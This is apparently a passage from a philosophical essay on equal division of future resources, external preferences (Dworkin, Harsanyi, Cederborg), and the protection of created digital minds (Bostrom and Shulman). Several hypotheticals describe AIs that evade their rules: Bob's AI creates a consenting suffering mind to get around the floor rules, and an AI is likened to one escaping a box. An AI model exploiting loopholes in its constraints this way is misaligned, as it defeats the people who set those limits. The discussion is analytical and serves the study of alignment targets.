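The reply from disagreement can also be used against other people. Thoughtful people disagree about whether a chicken's suffering matters, so a slaughterhouse owner can give a vegetarian the same reply that Ben gives Ada.

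### Dropping every preference about other people

In 1977 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed counting only personal preferences. As BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises his distinction, a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. His rule would exclude the external preferences of the paternalist, the believer and the sadist alike.

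Chang gives Dworkin's example of a white applicant who wants a law school to exclude black students. His preference is personal if he wants this because it improves his chances of getting in, and external if he wants it because he despises black people. An external preference can also be kind. Someone might be pleased when black students succeed but more pleased when white students do, and Dworkin would leave that preference out as well.

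He thought that counting external preferences amounts to counting some people twice. One of his examples, with numbers added, is a town that can afford either a theatre or a swimming pool. Five residents would use the theatre and four would use the pool. Another four would use neither, but they vote for the pool because each is the parent of a different swimmer. The pool wins by eight votes to five because each swimmer has two votes behind her, her own and her parent's. If the town counted only what people want for themselves, the theatre would win by five to four.

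The notation from the beginning shows the same thing for utilities. If a planner adds up everyone's total utility, the result is

$$\sum_i U_i = \sum_j \Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq j} a_{ij}\Big)\, v_j(x_j) + \sum_j \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}(x_j)$$

The bracket is the weight that person $j$'s own life receives in the total. A man with three devoted friends, each with an $a$ of 0.5 towards him, has a weight of 2.5. A woman whom three people dislike just as strongly has a weight of −0.5, so the total rises when her life gets worse. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice sets the three negative numbers to zero and raises her weight to 1, but the man still counts two and a half times as much. Dworkin's filter removes every $a$ and every $w$, which gives both a weight of 1.

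Harsanyi later moved to this broader filter. Chang reports that by 1988 he agreed with Dworkin that the nature of utilitarian ethics suggests excluding all external preferences, including altruistic ones. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi again leaves them out of social utility. He also considers whether wishes about the distant future or "remote parts of the universe" should count in judging how well off a person is. He suspected it hardly matters, since a sensible person would give such wishes very low priority. But as the example of Ada's cause showed, a wish with low priority on Earth can determine how someone uses nearly all of a large share, even if Harsanyi may be right about people with ordinary incomes.

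H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected to Dworkin's argument in 1979. In the town, each parent cast one vote, like everyone else. If the town ignores those votes, four of its thirteen residents have no say, so Hart thought the filter might undercount people instead of preventing double counting. Chang accepts the filter but thinks Hart has found a real gap. The parents' votes look like double counting only to someone who has already decided they shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

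Dworkin's fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews to have fewer. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences count equally, so they must regard the Nazi's theory as false. Dworkin concluded that they therefore can't treat a wish based on that theory as they would a taste for music.

Chang finds this too quick. By the same reasoning, utilitarians would have to ignore wishes based on any rival theory, even one as far from Nazism as Rawls's. Planners can also think someone's theory is false and still count what he wants without contradicting themselves. But they would then be making some people's lives worse to satisfy views they consider mistaken, simply because those views are popular. Ada might object too, because she thinks gambling is wrong, and a planner who counts her conviction as a loss of 3 units treats it as a matter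 of taste.

The argument about rival theories also doesn't apply to the swimmers' parents, who have no theory and just love their children. Chang excludes their votes because their concern is unequal. If the point of adding up preferences is to treat everybody's interests impartially, partial affection shouldn't change the result. This seems a better argument than double counting, and it fits the formula. If everyone cared equally about everyone else, all the brackets would be the same size, and dropping the $a$ terms wouldn't change the ranking.

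Some writers would drop only the preferences that deny other people's equal worth. This would exclude the Nazi's preferences. But as Chang notes, many moral convictions about how others should live don't deny anyone's equal worth. Ada thinks gambling is as wrong for herself as it is for Ben, so her wish would still count under this rule.

Dworkin's own version would ignore the preference of an ascetic who wants to consume less, provided that others can have more, because that preference depends on a moral view about who should have what. Chang points out the strange consequence that a planner who ignored such preferences would have a reason to make the ascetic consume more and to discourage environmentalists from recycling. He corrects this by counting people's moral convictions where they concern their own lives and ignoring them where they concern other people's. Applied to shares, this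 means that Ada's faith is a good reason to keep her own share austere but gives her no claim on Ben's.

### Bidding for a quiet harbour

In 1981 Dworkin described a way to divide resources equally without sorting preferences into kinds. Shipwrecked people land on a fertile, uninhabited island. Each receives the same number of clamshells to bid with in an auction of everything on the island. Anyone may ask the auctioneer to split a lot, such as a field, into smaller ones. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody prefers another person's purchases to her own.

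Identical bundles would also leave nobody envious, but they could still be unfair. Dworkin imagines that the divider first trades all the island's wealth for plovers' eggs and old claret, then gives everyone the same amount of each. Someone who hates both has an equal share worth nothing to her. In the auction, she can bid for what she wants, and what she pays depends on how much others want the same things.

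Dworkin's scheme is an obvious forerunner of equal shares, since everyone starts with the same purchasing power and decides how to use it. He added a form of insurance against bad luck, such as disability, which most proposals for dividing galaxies lack.

Wishes about other people's lives have only a limited effect in the auction, because people can bid for things but not for each other's conduct. Suppose Ada and Ben have 100 shells each, and Ben would pay 30 for a site by the harbour where he could build a casino. If Ada can't bear the idea, she can pay 31 for the site and leave it empty. She then has 69 shells left for her church, and Ben still has all of his. Her objection counts only as far as she is willing to pay for it. She may be able to buy every suitable site on an island, but she can't outbid everybody for every galaxy.

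In a companion article of the same year, Dworkin argued against making people equally satisfied instead of giving them equal resources. One of his reasons was that aiming for equal satisfaction would entitle a bigot to compensation if he was miserable because society treats everybody equally. In the auction, the bigot gets the same number of shells as anyone else.

Dworkin returned to the auction in 1987 and argued that the lots should carry as few restrictions on their use as possible. If the auctioneer banned gambling before the sale, the harbour would be worth less to Ben, although he had as many shells as everyone else. A ban on gambling in every share would likewise leave the shares equal in size but make Ben's less useful to him than Ada's is to her. The same is true of any ban, including a ban on torture, so this can't be a decisive objection to all of them, but it does mean that anyone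 who proposes a ban has to show what it protects.

### Animals and others who are missing from the sum

Dworkin's filter removes kind preferences as well as interfering ones. Someone who wants a famine in another country to end has an external preference, and so does a vegetarian who wants nobody to slaughter animals.

In the famine case, ignoring the well-wishers removes only the extra weight their sympathy would have added, because the planner already counts the hungry people's own personal preference for eating. But if the sum includes only people, animals are counted only indirectly, through the vegetarian's concern. Ignoring that concern leaves them out entirely and doesn't correct any double counting, since they were counted only once.

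Suppose 100 people have access to a perfect substitute for meat. Ninety-five of them gain 0.1 each from eating real meat instead, a total of 9.5. The other five mind the slaughter intensely and lose 3 each, a total of 15. If every preference counts, the slaughter should stop. Dworkin's filter excludes the loss of 15, so the slaughter continues for a gain of 9.5.

Arbital sides with the five, since it would let a small minority that strongly opposes hurting animals be decisive. That result is attractive, but the arithmetic isn't specific to animals. If ninety-five people enjoy an occasional bet and five devout people lose 3 each whenever anyone gambles, the numbers are the same and gambling has to stop everywhere. Anyone who accepts the first conclusion but rejects the second must think the five vegetarians are right that the animals themselves have something to lose.

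In that case, it would be simpler to count the animals. If the slaughter harms them by 20, the planner can compare 20 with 9.5 without asking how anyone feels about it. Arbital gives three reasons for not including mammals among those whose wishes CEV extrapolates. First, we might be wrong to think that they matter, and if we are right, our own extrapolated volitions will protect them. Second, extrapolated animals might have very odd wishes, such as to become god-emperors who rule over other suffering animals. Third, many people may not care about animals, and to avoid a fight, those who do care should use some of their own bargaining strength to protect them.

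The second reason is about obeying animals, and it doesn't apply to someone who only wants to count their pain. The third is about fairness between people. A vegetarian may feel that protecting animals from the start would be more just, but someone else may not, and the programmers have no particular reason to side with the vegetarian. This argument is reasonable if the only question is who should give something up to satisfy the vegetarian's wish. It is much less reasonable if the animals have a claim of their own, because their protection then depends on how much bargaining strength the people who care about them can spare.

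A believer can use this argument as well. If the planner may count chickens' interests because the vegetarians are right about chickens, she may ask why he leaves out God's. The planner has to answer that he finds the evidence that chickens suffer much better than the evidence for what God wants. That is a sensible answer, but it is a judgement about which beings have interests, and he can't derive it from Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences.

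The filter has less of a downside under equal shares, because it applies only to collective decisions. Ada can still give part of her own share to the hungry, or turn it into a sanctuary. If she wants to save the animals in other people's shares, she can try to buy out the owners. The five could do that here, since they would give as much as 15 to stop something worth 9.5.

### Asking the person concerned

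Cederborg proposed a rule for which external preferences an AI should ignore. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he applies it to the parliament in which a few fanatics could extort terrible concessions. The AI ignores a preference about any member of the group unless it counts as concern for that member's well-being, or unless that member would approve of the AI taking it into account.

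The rule easily excludes the fanatics' wish to punish heretics, because that wish isn't concern for the heretics' well-being and the heretics wouldn't approve of it. The fanatics' delegates can therefore no longer threaten anybody with it. Cederborg says this works on any common-sense reading of the terms. The rule also treats kindness better than Dworkin's filter, because it still counts a wish that Steve recover from an illness.

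But the clause about well-being also covers paternalistic preferences. Ada's fear that the casinos will ruin Ben is concern for his well-being, so the AI takes it into account however much he objects. If a billion people share her fear, a billion delegates will bargain to close the casinos, and Ben has one delegate to defend them. The AI also takes into account a believer's wish that Ben be saved. It might even have to count an inquisitor's wish to torture a heretic, if he sincerely thinks the pain will spare the heretic much worse pain in the next life. His motive is concern for the heretic's well-being, so the AI would have to reject his theology to exclude him on the commonsense ground that torturing people isn't a way of caring about them.

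How much the first clause matters depends on who defines well-being. Harsanyi thought it morally unacceptable to impose other people's values on competent adults. If the AI judges Ben's good by Ben's own true preferences, as Harsanyi did, it will count Ada's concern only where an informed Ben would also want the casinos closed. An informed Ben would then nearly always approve of counting it, though a very proud man might refuse help that he knew was good for him. The second clause would therefore be enough. If the AI uses a standard that doesn't depend on what Ben wants, the first clause makes a real difference, because it can admit wishes that an informed Ben would reject.

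In Cederborg's later paper, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, everyone except Dave wants him to stop being the kind of person who likes cracking his knuckles. They all feel equally strongly about it, agree on everything else, and have no views about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants would alter Dave. An AI that gives each person meaningful influence over which preferences about that person it adopts would leave him alone, since he doesn't want to change. But if the others also believed that the habit was bad for him, the earlier rule would count their wish as concern for his well-being, and Dave would lose his protection. The 2025 essay states the requirement in terms of influence, with no exception for well-being, so it protects Dave better.

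It is also unclear what a preference is "about". A vegetarian can say her wish to end slaughter is about pigs, in which case it needs no person's approval and counts in full. The farmer can say it is about him, since he would have to stop, and he doesn't approve. Likewise, Ada can say her wish for universal worship is about God, while Ben can say it is about him. Chang notices a similar difficulty in Dworkin's distinction. If living in a universe without casinos is a good that Ada enjoys, her wish to close Ben's casino becomes a personal preference. To prevent this, Dworkin needs a narrower definition of a good, perhaps one limited to her own physical experiences.

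One possible test is whether the preference mentions Steve, but a fanatic could easily get around this by asking the AI to punish whoever lives in a particular house. Another test is whether Steve's actions could satisfy or frustrate the preference. Every $w_{ij}(x_j)$ is then about $j$, because it depends on how $j$ uses his share. But the wish that nobody should torture anybody would then count as being about the torturer, and the AI would have to ask for his approval. The wish is also about his victim, and the rule doesn't specify what happens when one of them approves and the other doesn't. Whoever designs the AI has to decide such cases, and their views on casinos, pigs and God will probably affect the decision.

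Despite these problems, Cederborg has a serious argument for giving people influence over the preferences an AI adopts instead of relying on their influence over outcomes. In any scheme that serves the wishes of billions of people together, Steve's influence over the outcome is negligible. Rules that forbid the AI to do particular things to him may not protect him either, because a clever AI that wants to hurt him will look for ways around them, such as harming whatever he cares about. Steve is much safer if the AI never adopts the wish to hurt him, so Cederborg wants him to have a say in which preferences it adopts.

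He also argues that designers can't solve the problem by finding out more accurately what the group wants. Suppose Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave none of his cells alive. An AI that serves Gregg perfectly will kill every cell in his body, and this won't be a mistake, because Gregg and his cells are different kinds of thing. A group is just as different from its members, so an AI can understand the group correctly and still serve it in a way that turns out badly for Steve.

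Equal shares give Ben control over what happens inside his borders, but no say over which wishes about him Ada's AI will adopt. Cederborg considers this kind of protection insufficient. Ada's AI might spend centuries looking for lawful ways to make gambling miserable, such as buying the stars around Ben's share or sending his guests endless sermons. If the rule about approval applied to her AI, without the exception for well-being, the AI would need Ben's permission before acting on her dislike of his casinos. He would happily let it offer to pay him to close them, but he would not let it try to use Roko's veto. Ada could still trade with Ben but could no longer use her share against him.

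## May someone create suffering inside their own share?

Cederborg's rule about approval protects Ben because he already exists and has an AI that represents him. Suppose Ben fills a planet with new minds and makes them miserable. Those minds hold no shares, had no say in how resources were divided, and depend on an AI that works for Ben.

A scheme that counts only shareholders can protect them only through other people's nosy preferences. Suppose Ben gets 3 from a world of a thousand minds, each of whom loses 50. Five other shareholders know about it, and each minds enough to lose 0.5. The total for shareholders is

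$$3 - 5 \times 0.5 = +0.5$$

so Ben's world counts as an improvement. The 50,000 units that the created minds lose don't appear in the calculation.

If equal shares are a kind of peace settlement, leaving out minds that don't exist yet is less arbitrary than it looks. People alive now could fight over the galaxies, so each gets a share in return for not fighting, while minds that don't exist yet can't threaten anyone. But this explains only whose agreement the division needs. It gives no reason to disregard what happens to everyone else.

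### Outsiders, motives and victims

Other shareholders' objections could be the basis for a ban. With seven objectors instead of five, the total would be −0.5 and a planner would stop Ben. If two of them later lost interest, he could start again, although nothing would have changed for the thousand minds. He could also pay the objectors to accept it, or they could pay him to stop. Casinos could be banned in the same way if enough neighbours were angry about them.

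*The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom 2018) compares kicking over a pyramid of pebbles with kicking a dog. Someone who kicks over a pyramid you stacked may have wronged you, but he hasn't wronged the pyramid. If he kicks your dog with your permission, which you gave because you dislike dogs, he hasn't wronged you but has still harmed the dog. A ban that depends on outsiders' objections leaves out the harm to Ben's minds, as if they were pebbles.

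Banning only suffering caused out of malice, in the spirit of Harsanyi's exclusion, would stop a sadist but not people who cause terrible suffering without ill will. A historian who wonders whether Napoleon would have won at Waterloo on dry ground might simulate the battle a million times with soldiers who feel their wounds. A priest whose rite calls for a sacrifice might create the victim and treat it with reverence. Somebody else might start ten million minds to do a calculation and then forget about them. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that people who create digital minds (minds that run on computers) may lack normal parental instincts. The minds may then have bad lives because their creators mistreat them or because of how they are made.

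Suffering may even occur when nobody meant to create a mind. An AI that tries to predict a woman's behaviour might model her in such detail that the model can suffer. Bostrom calls harm to conscious beings inside an AI's own thinking "mind crime". Bostrom and Shulman think a contented digital actor may play a grieving widow, as human actors do. But if the actor works by modelling the widow internally, that model might really grieve while the actor feels fine.

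A ban could also rest on a claim that belongs to the victim. As *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* explains, if you owe someone a duty, she has a claim against you, and you wrong her in particular if you fail in that duty. Such a claim protects the thousand minds regardless of the neighbours' feelings or Ben's motive. However, it requires a theory of moral status, meaning a theory of which beings matter for their own sake.

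*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that if two beings deserve different degrees of moral consideration, they must differ in some relevant way. Some possible AIs don't differ from humans in any relevant way, so those AIs deserve similar consideration. The conclusion is deliberately weak, because it doesn't specify which AIs these are or whether anyone will build one.

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that two beings have the same moral status if they function alike and have the same experiences, even if one is made of silicon or came into existence differently. If so, Ben can't defend himself by saying that he made the minds, since that is a fact about how they came into existence. Having made them may even count against him, because many people think that parents have special duties to their own children beyond those they owe to any child.

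A planner will still often be unsure whether anyone is suffering. Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one of them hears what might be knocking. The other replies that they should go ahead because it might only be the wind. That would be reckless, and so would letting Ben do whatever he likes to minds that are probably conscious. But this argument is strongest when precautions require little sacrifice, and a ban could make shareholders give up quite a lot.

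### The case for leaving shareholders alone

Equal shares are attractive because nobody has to justify her way of life to her neighbours. If others may enter Ben's share whenever they think something terrible is happening there, he controls it only as long as they approve.

But the philosophical argument for this kind of control also limits it. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) describes rights as boundaries on what other people may do. Nozick based them on the fact that people are separate individuals with their own lives to lead, and so are not tools for other people's purposes. This reasoning protects anyone Ben creates from Ben, just as it protects Ben from Ada. Nozick held that a person has claims even against a creator who made him in order to violate those claims.

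That helps a created mind that resembles a human adult more than one that resembles a mouse. Nozick connected full rights with the ability to shape one's life according to an overall plan, an ability that mice and young children lack. He thought animals also matter, but a defender of Ben could say they matter too little to justify entering his share.

A more practical danger is that a ban will widen. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including private computers. But they add that other laws, such as minimum wages, drug prohibitions and gambling rules, might also apply inside the same computers. Once inspectors are looking for torture in Ben's share, they would need only new instructions to look for gambling too. Roko thinks that in present-day societies, governments using the law against individuals is generally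 a bigger problem than individuals being too powerful to police.

People could also stretch the word "suffering". Ada might sincerely say that Ben's gamblers are suffering, or that a mind without God is in torment. A narrow definition that is very hard to amend would help, but the people who write it may get it wrong.

A strict ban would also prevent many good lives. Nearly every human life contains some pain, so a rule against creating any mind that will ever suffer would forbid having children. Even a rule against creating miserable lives could prevent many good ones if it required certainty. Suppose an AI can reduce the chance of a miserable life to one in a million, and Ada wants to create a billion people. She should expect about 1,000 of them to be miserable and 999,999,000 to be glad they exist, but the rule would prevent all of these lives. It seems better to require that someone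 watch for misery and relieve it quickly, although that still allows some suffering.

### Asking a mind whether it wants to exist

ELYSIUM has a floor rule, one that binds every share no matter what its holder wants. Roko words it as "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it". The last part means that Ben's enjoyment can't outweigh his victim's suffering, however great the enjoyment is. According to Cederborg, ELYSIUM also requires every created mind to consent enthusiastically to being created.

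It is hard to get a mind's consent before creating it. Ben's AI could create the mind in a comfortable state, explain what its life would be like and delete it if it declined, but the AI would already have created the mind without its consent. The AI could try to predict its answer, but a prediction detailed enough to be reliable might itself be a conscious mind.

Cederborg sets these difficulties aside and assumes that everyone follows both rules perfectly. His example again involves Bob, who wishes nobody harm but thinks that an ethical AI must punish heretics such as Steve. Bob's AI can't torture Steve or any mind it creates, so it looks for a mind that will consent to exist and then suffer without anybody torturing it.

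Bob's AI finds OldSteve, the person Steve would become if certain things happened to him. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to be created, so he consents enthusiastically. He then suffers horribly because of how his mind works. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself, doesn't believe in any such duty, and is horrified. The AI can make many slightly different copies of OldSteve and keep them alive for a very long time.

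Roko replied that this is a problem only if the AIs acting for shareholders are much more capable than the AIs that check for aggression. Cederborg answered that better checkers wouldn't help, because Bob's AI hasn't broken any rule. Roko then suggested that AIs could help negotiate a fuller set of rules when ELYSIUM is set up. Cederborg expects a clever AI to get around those too, much as an AI trying to escape from a box would find a way out that its builders had missed.

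This objection is strong against a list of forbidden acts but weaker against a rule about results. A rule that no created mind may be miserable for most of its life, whatever the cause, would forbid OldSteve. Bob's AI would need to find a kind of suffering that the rule's definition of misery doesn't cover. It might well find one, but a good definition would at least cover the most obvious horrors.

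Roko suggests requiring informed consent and testing how much of a mind's existence is miserable. The test would need to measure intensity as well as time, because a mind that lived for a thousand years and could be miserable for only 1 percent of its time could still spend ten years in agony.

Roko also points to Archipelago, the blogger Scott Alexander's imaginary world of self-governing communities. There, every child has to take a class about the other communities and learns how to leave. A similar class might help a created mind that stays with its owner because it knows nothing else, but it wouldn't help OldSteve, who already has all the relevant information and thinks he ought to stay.

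Bostrom and Shulman are stricter. They think that AIs able to judge their own creation should be likely to approve of it, but they would try not to create a mind that will probably be miserable, even with its approval. Otherwise, people could design minds to consent to misery. Bostrom and Shulman also worry about a less obviously sinister case, in which one unusually compliant mind copies itself because employers want such workers. Every copy might give informed consent, and together they could form an enormous exploited underclass.

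### Would the created mind have been better off?

Many created minds would be less unfortunate than OldSteve. Roko imagines a man called Reedspacer, who wants to live in a volcano lair with women who have some catlike features. The women he creates consent and are reasonably happy, but they never meet any other men, and their only purpose in life is to keep him company. Roko says this is arguably a form of consensual harm. He expects something like it to be common, because most people would want a private world full of other people who rank below them.

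Roko also acknowledges that a ban would make Reedspacer sad and deprive his companions of lives they would have enjoyed.

This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. We usually say that an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Suppose one of Reedspacer's companions has a life worth 20 to her. He could instead have created a more independent woman with a life worth 80, but that would have been somebody else. The companion can't complain that he denied her the better life, because she would never have had it.

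Many people still feel that he should have created the more independent woman, but if so, it is hard to say who he owed this to. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* illustrates a duty owed to nobody with an imagined case in which eating bananas is wrong even when everyone agrees to it and would benefit. A ban on Reedspacer's lair would be rather like a ban on eating bananas, since he wants the lair, his companions are glad to exist, and the objections come from outsiders. A victim's claim can justify a ban on creating miserable lives, but it gives much less support to a ban on creating lives that are merely narrow.

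The non-identity problem is a much weaker excuse if Reedspacer mistreats the companions. Suppose a companion's life would be worth 100 if he never beat her, but he beats her one day, which lowers its value to 90. He may say that her life is still good overall and that he would never have created her unless he could beat her. But once she exists, he can choose not to beat her, and her life would then be worth 100. This is why Nozick thought that creating someone whose life is good overall doesn't entitle the creator to do whatever he likes to her.

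OldSteve is a harder case because his suffering is part of his design. A happier version might be a different person, so perhaps Bob's AI hasn't denied OldSteve anything. But we don't need that comparison if his life is worse than no life at all. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes an "asymmetric" view, on which we have no duty to create happy people but strong reasons not to create people whose lives aren't worth living. On this view, existing people should make large sacrifices to prevent digital minds with enormously bad lives. OldSteve's consent doesn't change this unless consenting somehow makes his life worth living.

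A stricter view holds that we have duties only to people who already exist. On this view, we have no reason to stop Ben before he creates his thousand minds, but he would have to look after them as soon as they exist, which would defeat the purpose if he wanted them to suffer. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this view also implies we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and most people reject that.

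Another version of the asymmetry requires only that the future contain more happiness than suffering overall. Ben could then create a hell if he also created a large enough heaven to offset it. The happy minds in heaven wouldn't help the ones in hell, though the arrangement might satisfy someone who cares only about the total.

Some people might object to designing minds to approve of their lives, even if the lives are good. Many would find it disturbing if parents engineered a child to want whatever suited the parents. Shulman and Bostrom think the digital case differs in two ways. A programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. And an engineered child might have deeper wishes that conflict with the ones her parents chose, while a designer might be able to avoid such conflicts in a digital mind. Reedspacer's companions may therefore have no suppressed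 wish to leave, though someone would have to check that.

### Inspecting shares or hiding them

Someone has to enforce a floor rule. Bostrom and Shulman point out that people could create, imprison and abuse digital minds invisibly inside a computer, and that society may need something like child protective services for them. This would require monitoring, but they suggest that a digital inspector could protect privacy. It would get full access to a computer, report whether anyone there is committing a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. Its code could be public so that anyone can check how it works. Ada could then learn whether anyone is being tortured in Ben's share without learning about his casinos.

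The inspector would have to live in the share, because messages between galaxies take so long, and watch all the time. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than human brains. At a million times human speed, a mind would live through about 2,700 years in a day, so even a daily visit could come far too late. Better cryptography might also make some things easier to hide.

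Checking before Ben creates the minds might be more effective. Bostrom describes how Britain regulates experiments on living vertebrates and on cephalopods such as octopuses. The project, the researchers and the laboratory need licences, and each project's application must weigh its harms and benefits. Researchers are supposed to replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and reduce their pain. The Waterloo historian could follow similar rules by using soldiers who behave realistically but feel nothing. That should be enough if he only wants to know who wins, but it may not satisfy a priest who thinks God wants a real sacrifice.

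Any such system requires a way to tell which programs can suffer. Yudkowsky has suggested looking for a test that returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may often return "don't know", but it must never wrongly clear a person. Ben could then run any program that passed, with no further checks. This would work well if most ordinary programs passed, but if the test returned "don't know" for nearly everything interesting, his share would be under constant inspection.

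Mind crime makes inspection more intrusive still. If Ben imagines torturing someone today, nobody gets hurt. If he moved his mind onto a computer and expanded it enormously, he might be able to imagine a victim so vividly that the victim was conscious. Bostrom and Shulman think protective rules may therefore have to cover an AI's private thoughts. A shareholder who had become a digital mind could reasonably find that frightening, even if she never intended to hurt anyone.

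Another approach is to limit what shareholders can learn about each other. Roko's "cosmic block" would let a shareholder hide her utopia from others, except for specified tests such as whether anyone is being tortured there. *Stratified Utopia* proposes firewalls that stop information from passing from the outer regions to the inner ones. People near Earth could then go on caring about ordinary things without constantly comparing their lives with vast projects elsewhere. The firewalls would also protect them from outsiders who might try to change their values.

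These may be good reasons to block information, but hiding the torture doesn't help the victims or satisfy Ada's wish that nobody be tortured. Ignorance wouldn't satisfy a wish that there be no heresy either. Suppose Ada could either end the torture in Ben's share but go on believing that it continued, or take a pill that made her believe it had stopped when it hadn't. She would take the pill if she cared about her own peace of mind, but if she cares about the victims, she will end the torture and put up with the distress.

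Blocking information can make things worse for the victims, because people who might have helped them never find out what is happening. Cederborg notes that, with Roko's veto, Steve might give up some of his resources to stop what Bob's AI does to OldSteve. Behind a cosmic block, Steve would never know about it. The permitted test wouldn't help either, since nobody is torturing OldSteve.

Roko also hoped to use a block to hide Steve from Bob's AI. Cederborg replied that this would require deleting Bob's memories of Steve, including every conversation about him, which would make Bob's extrapolated volition harder to work out. A clever AI might also find Steve through his influence on his friends, family and colleagues. Roko noted a further problem, that Bob's AI could create a victim modelled on someone similar to Steve.

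Firewalls also conflict with informed consent. A created mind can't sensibly choose between staying with Ben and leaving if it doesn't know there is anywhere else to go. *Stratified Utopia* admits that keeping people in the inner regions ignorant seems unjust, since they could have better lives further out. It suggests moving them outwards when they die if they would endorse this on reflection, but someone in Ben's hell could suffer for a very long time before then.

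An inspector that reports only whether anyone is breaking the floor rule avoids most of these conflicts. It can tell created minds how to leave without telling Ada anything about Ben's private life. Ada then has to trust the inspector's standards, which she may consider too lax.

### Should created minds get shares?

Created minds could protect themselves better if they held shares. But if every new mind received an equal share from the common stock, people would have a reason to create as many minds as possible. Suppose Ben, one of eight billion shareholders, creates another eight billion minds who want what he wants. A new equal division would halve everybody's share, but Ben and his creations together would control just over half of all resources. Other people would have to copy him or lose most of their influence.

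Shulman and Bostrom discuss the same problem for a universal basic income and for voting. If digital minds are cheap to make and each has the same right to an income, their numbers could grow until an equal payment was too small to keep a human alive. If each has a vote, someone could win elections by making more of them. They imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. We would probably limit this with quotas or require parents to put up enough money beforehand to support each child. If people could copy themselves, they might have to share one vote with their copies.

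A similar rule could apply to shares. If created minds got their resources only from their creator's share, Ben couldn't gain resources from other people's shares by creating more minds. If he created nine and split his share equally with them, he would keep a tenth of it.

But he could design the nine to hand everything back to him. To prevent this, the rule could give each of them something they can't give away, such as enough resources to leave and live elsewhere. That might not take much, since Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to need much less than humans. It would also make the right to leave more useful, because a mind that left with nothing would depend on another shareholder's charity.

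Created minds could have rights without shares. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* complains that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse a single being who gets far more out of resources than a human does with a great many beings whose combined claims outweigh ours. Large numbers alone are enough to cause trouble for shares, even if each mind's claim is ordinary. But a trillion minds can have a right not to be tortured without reducing anyone else's protection, and Ben can't gain resources or votes by creating more minds with that right.

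Some rights are harder to provide. Shulman and Bostrom think people may constantly delete digital minds and replace them with newer ones if current software practices continue. A ban on suffering would allow Ben to delete his minds painlessly after an hour, even if they could have lived for centuries and wanted to. A right to go on living would stop him, but somebody would have to keep supplying the minds with energy. If Ben had to pay for that energy, he would probably create fewer minds, including fewer happy ones.

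Counting minds may also be harder than counting people. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticises Bostrom and Shulman for adapting something like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a future in which its basic concepts may no longer apply. If Ben runs the same program on two computers, it's unclear whether he has created one new shareholder or two. A rule against suffering avoids some of this difficulty, because an inspector can check for agony without first deciding how many people are feeling it. Bostrom and Shulman think running the program twice produces twice as much experience, so a second copy of a hell would be as bad as the first.

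### A ban before the division

If people agree on a floor rule before they divide the resources, Ben never receives a right to torture anyone. If they wait until afterwards, he can say they are taking something from him, and perhaps demand compensation. He might also have already sent out machines, which nobody can catch, to build his hell in another galaxy.

People with very different values could support an early ban. Shulman and Bostrom argue that humanity can thrive without creating lives worse than any human life, and that avoiding such lives is extremely important on many moral views. They would therefore include limits on producing misery efficiently in a compromise between humans and digital minds, even if humans had to give something up.

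A ban matters most to people with suffering-focused views, who think preventing severe suffering is more important than creating happiness. Such a person may prefer an empty universe to an equal division that allows torture, as in the earlier example where hell filled 1 percent of the shares, so she would have a reason to oppose the whole scheme. An effective ban would give her much less to fear, although it would not prevent all suffering.

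Someone who adds up happiness and suffering may be less worried, depending on how bad the worst lives can be compared with how good the best can be. Human pain can seem much stronger than any pleasure, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest an evolutionary reason. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having any more offspring, while no single meal or mating can improve its prospects nearly as much in the same time. They think engineered minds might feel pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. If so, a heaven could offset a hell of similar size, and a hell using 1 percent of resources would look small beside a heaven using the other 99 percent. A suffering-focused critic would reply that bliss in one mind doesn't make up for agony in another. The victims could say the same, so this calculation doesn't weaken a ban based on their own claims.

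Deciding early is risky because people don't yet understand digital minds very well. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could accidentally remove the will to reverse them. A badly written ban might prevent trillions of good lives, or fail to protect a kind of mind that suffers in an unfamiliar way.

Starting with a strict but temporary rule would reduce this risk. For example, shareholders might need a licence to create any mind that could suffer, until people understood such minds better. If the delay lasted a thousand years and the shares stayed usable for ten billion, shareholders would lose about a ten-millionth of that time. People could relax the rule if it proved too strict, but they couldn't undo suffering that had already happened. The rule would need a fair way to end, since those who dislike other people's plans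 might try to keep it forever.
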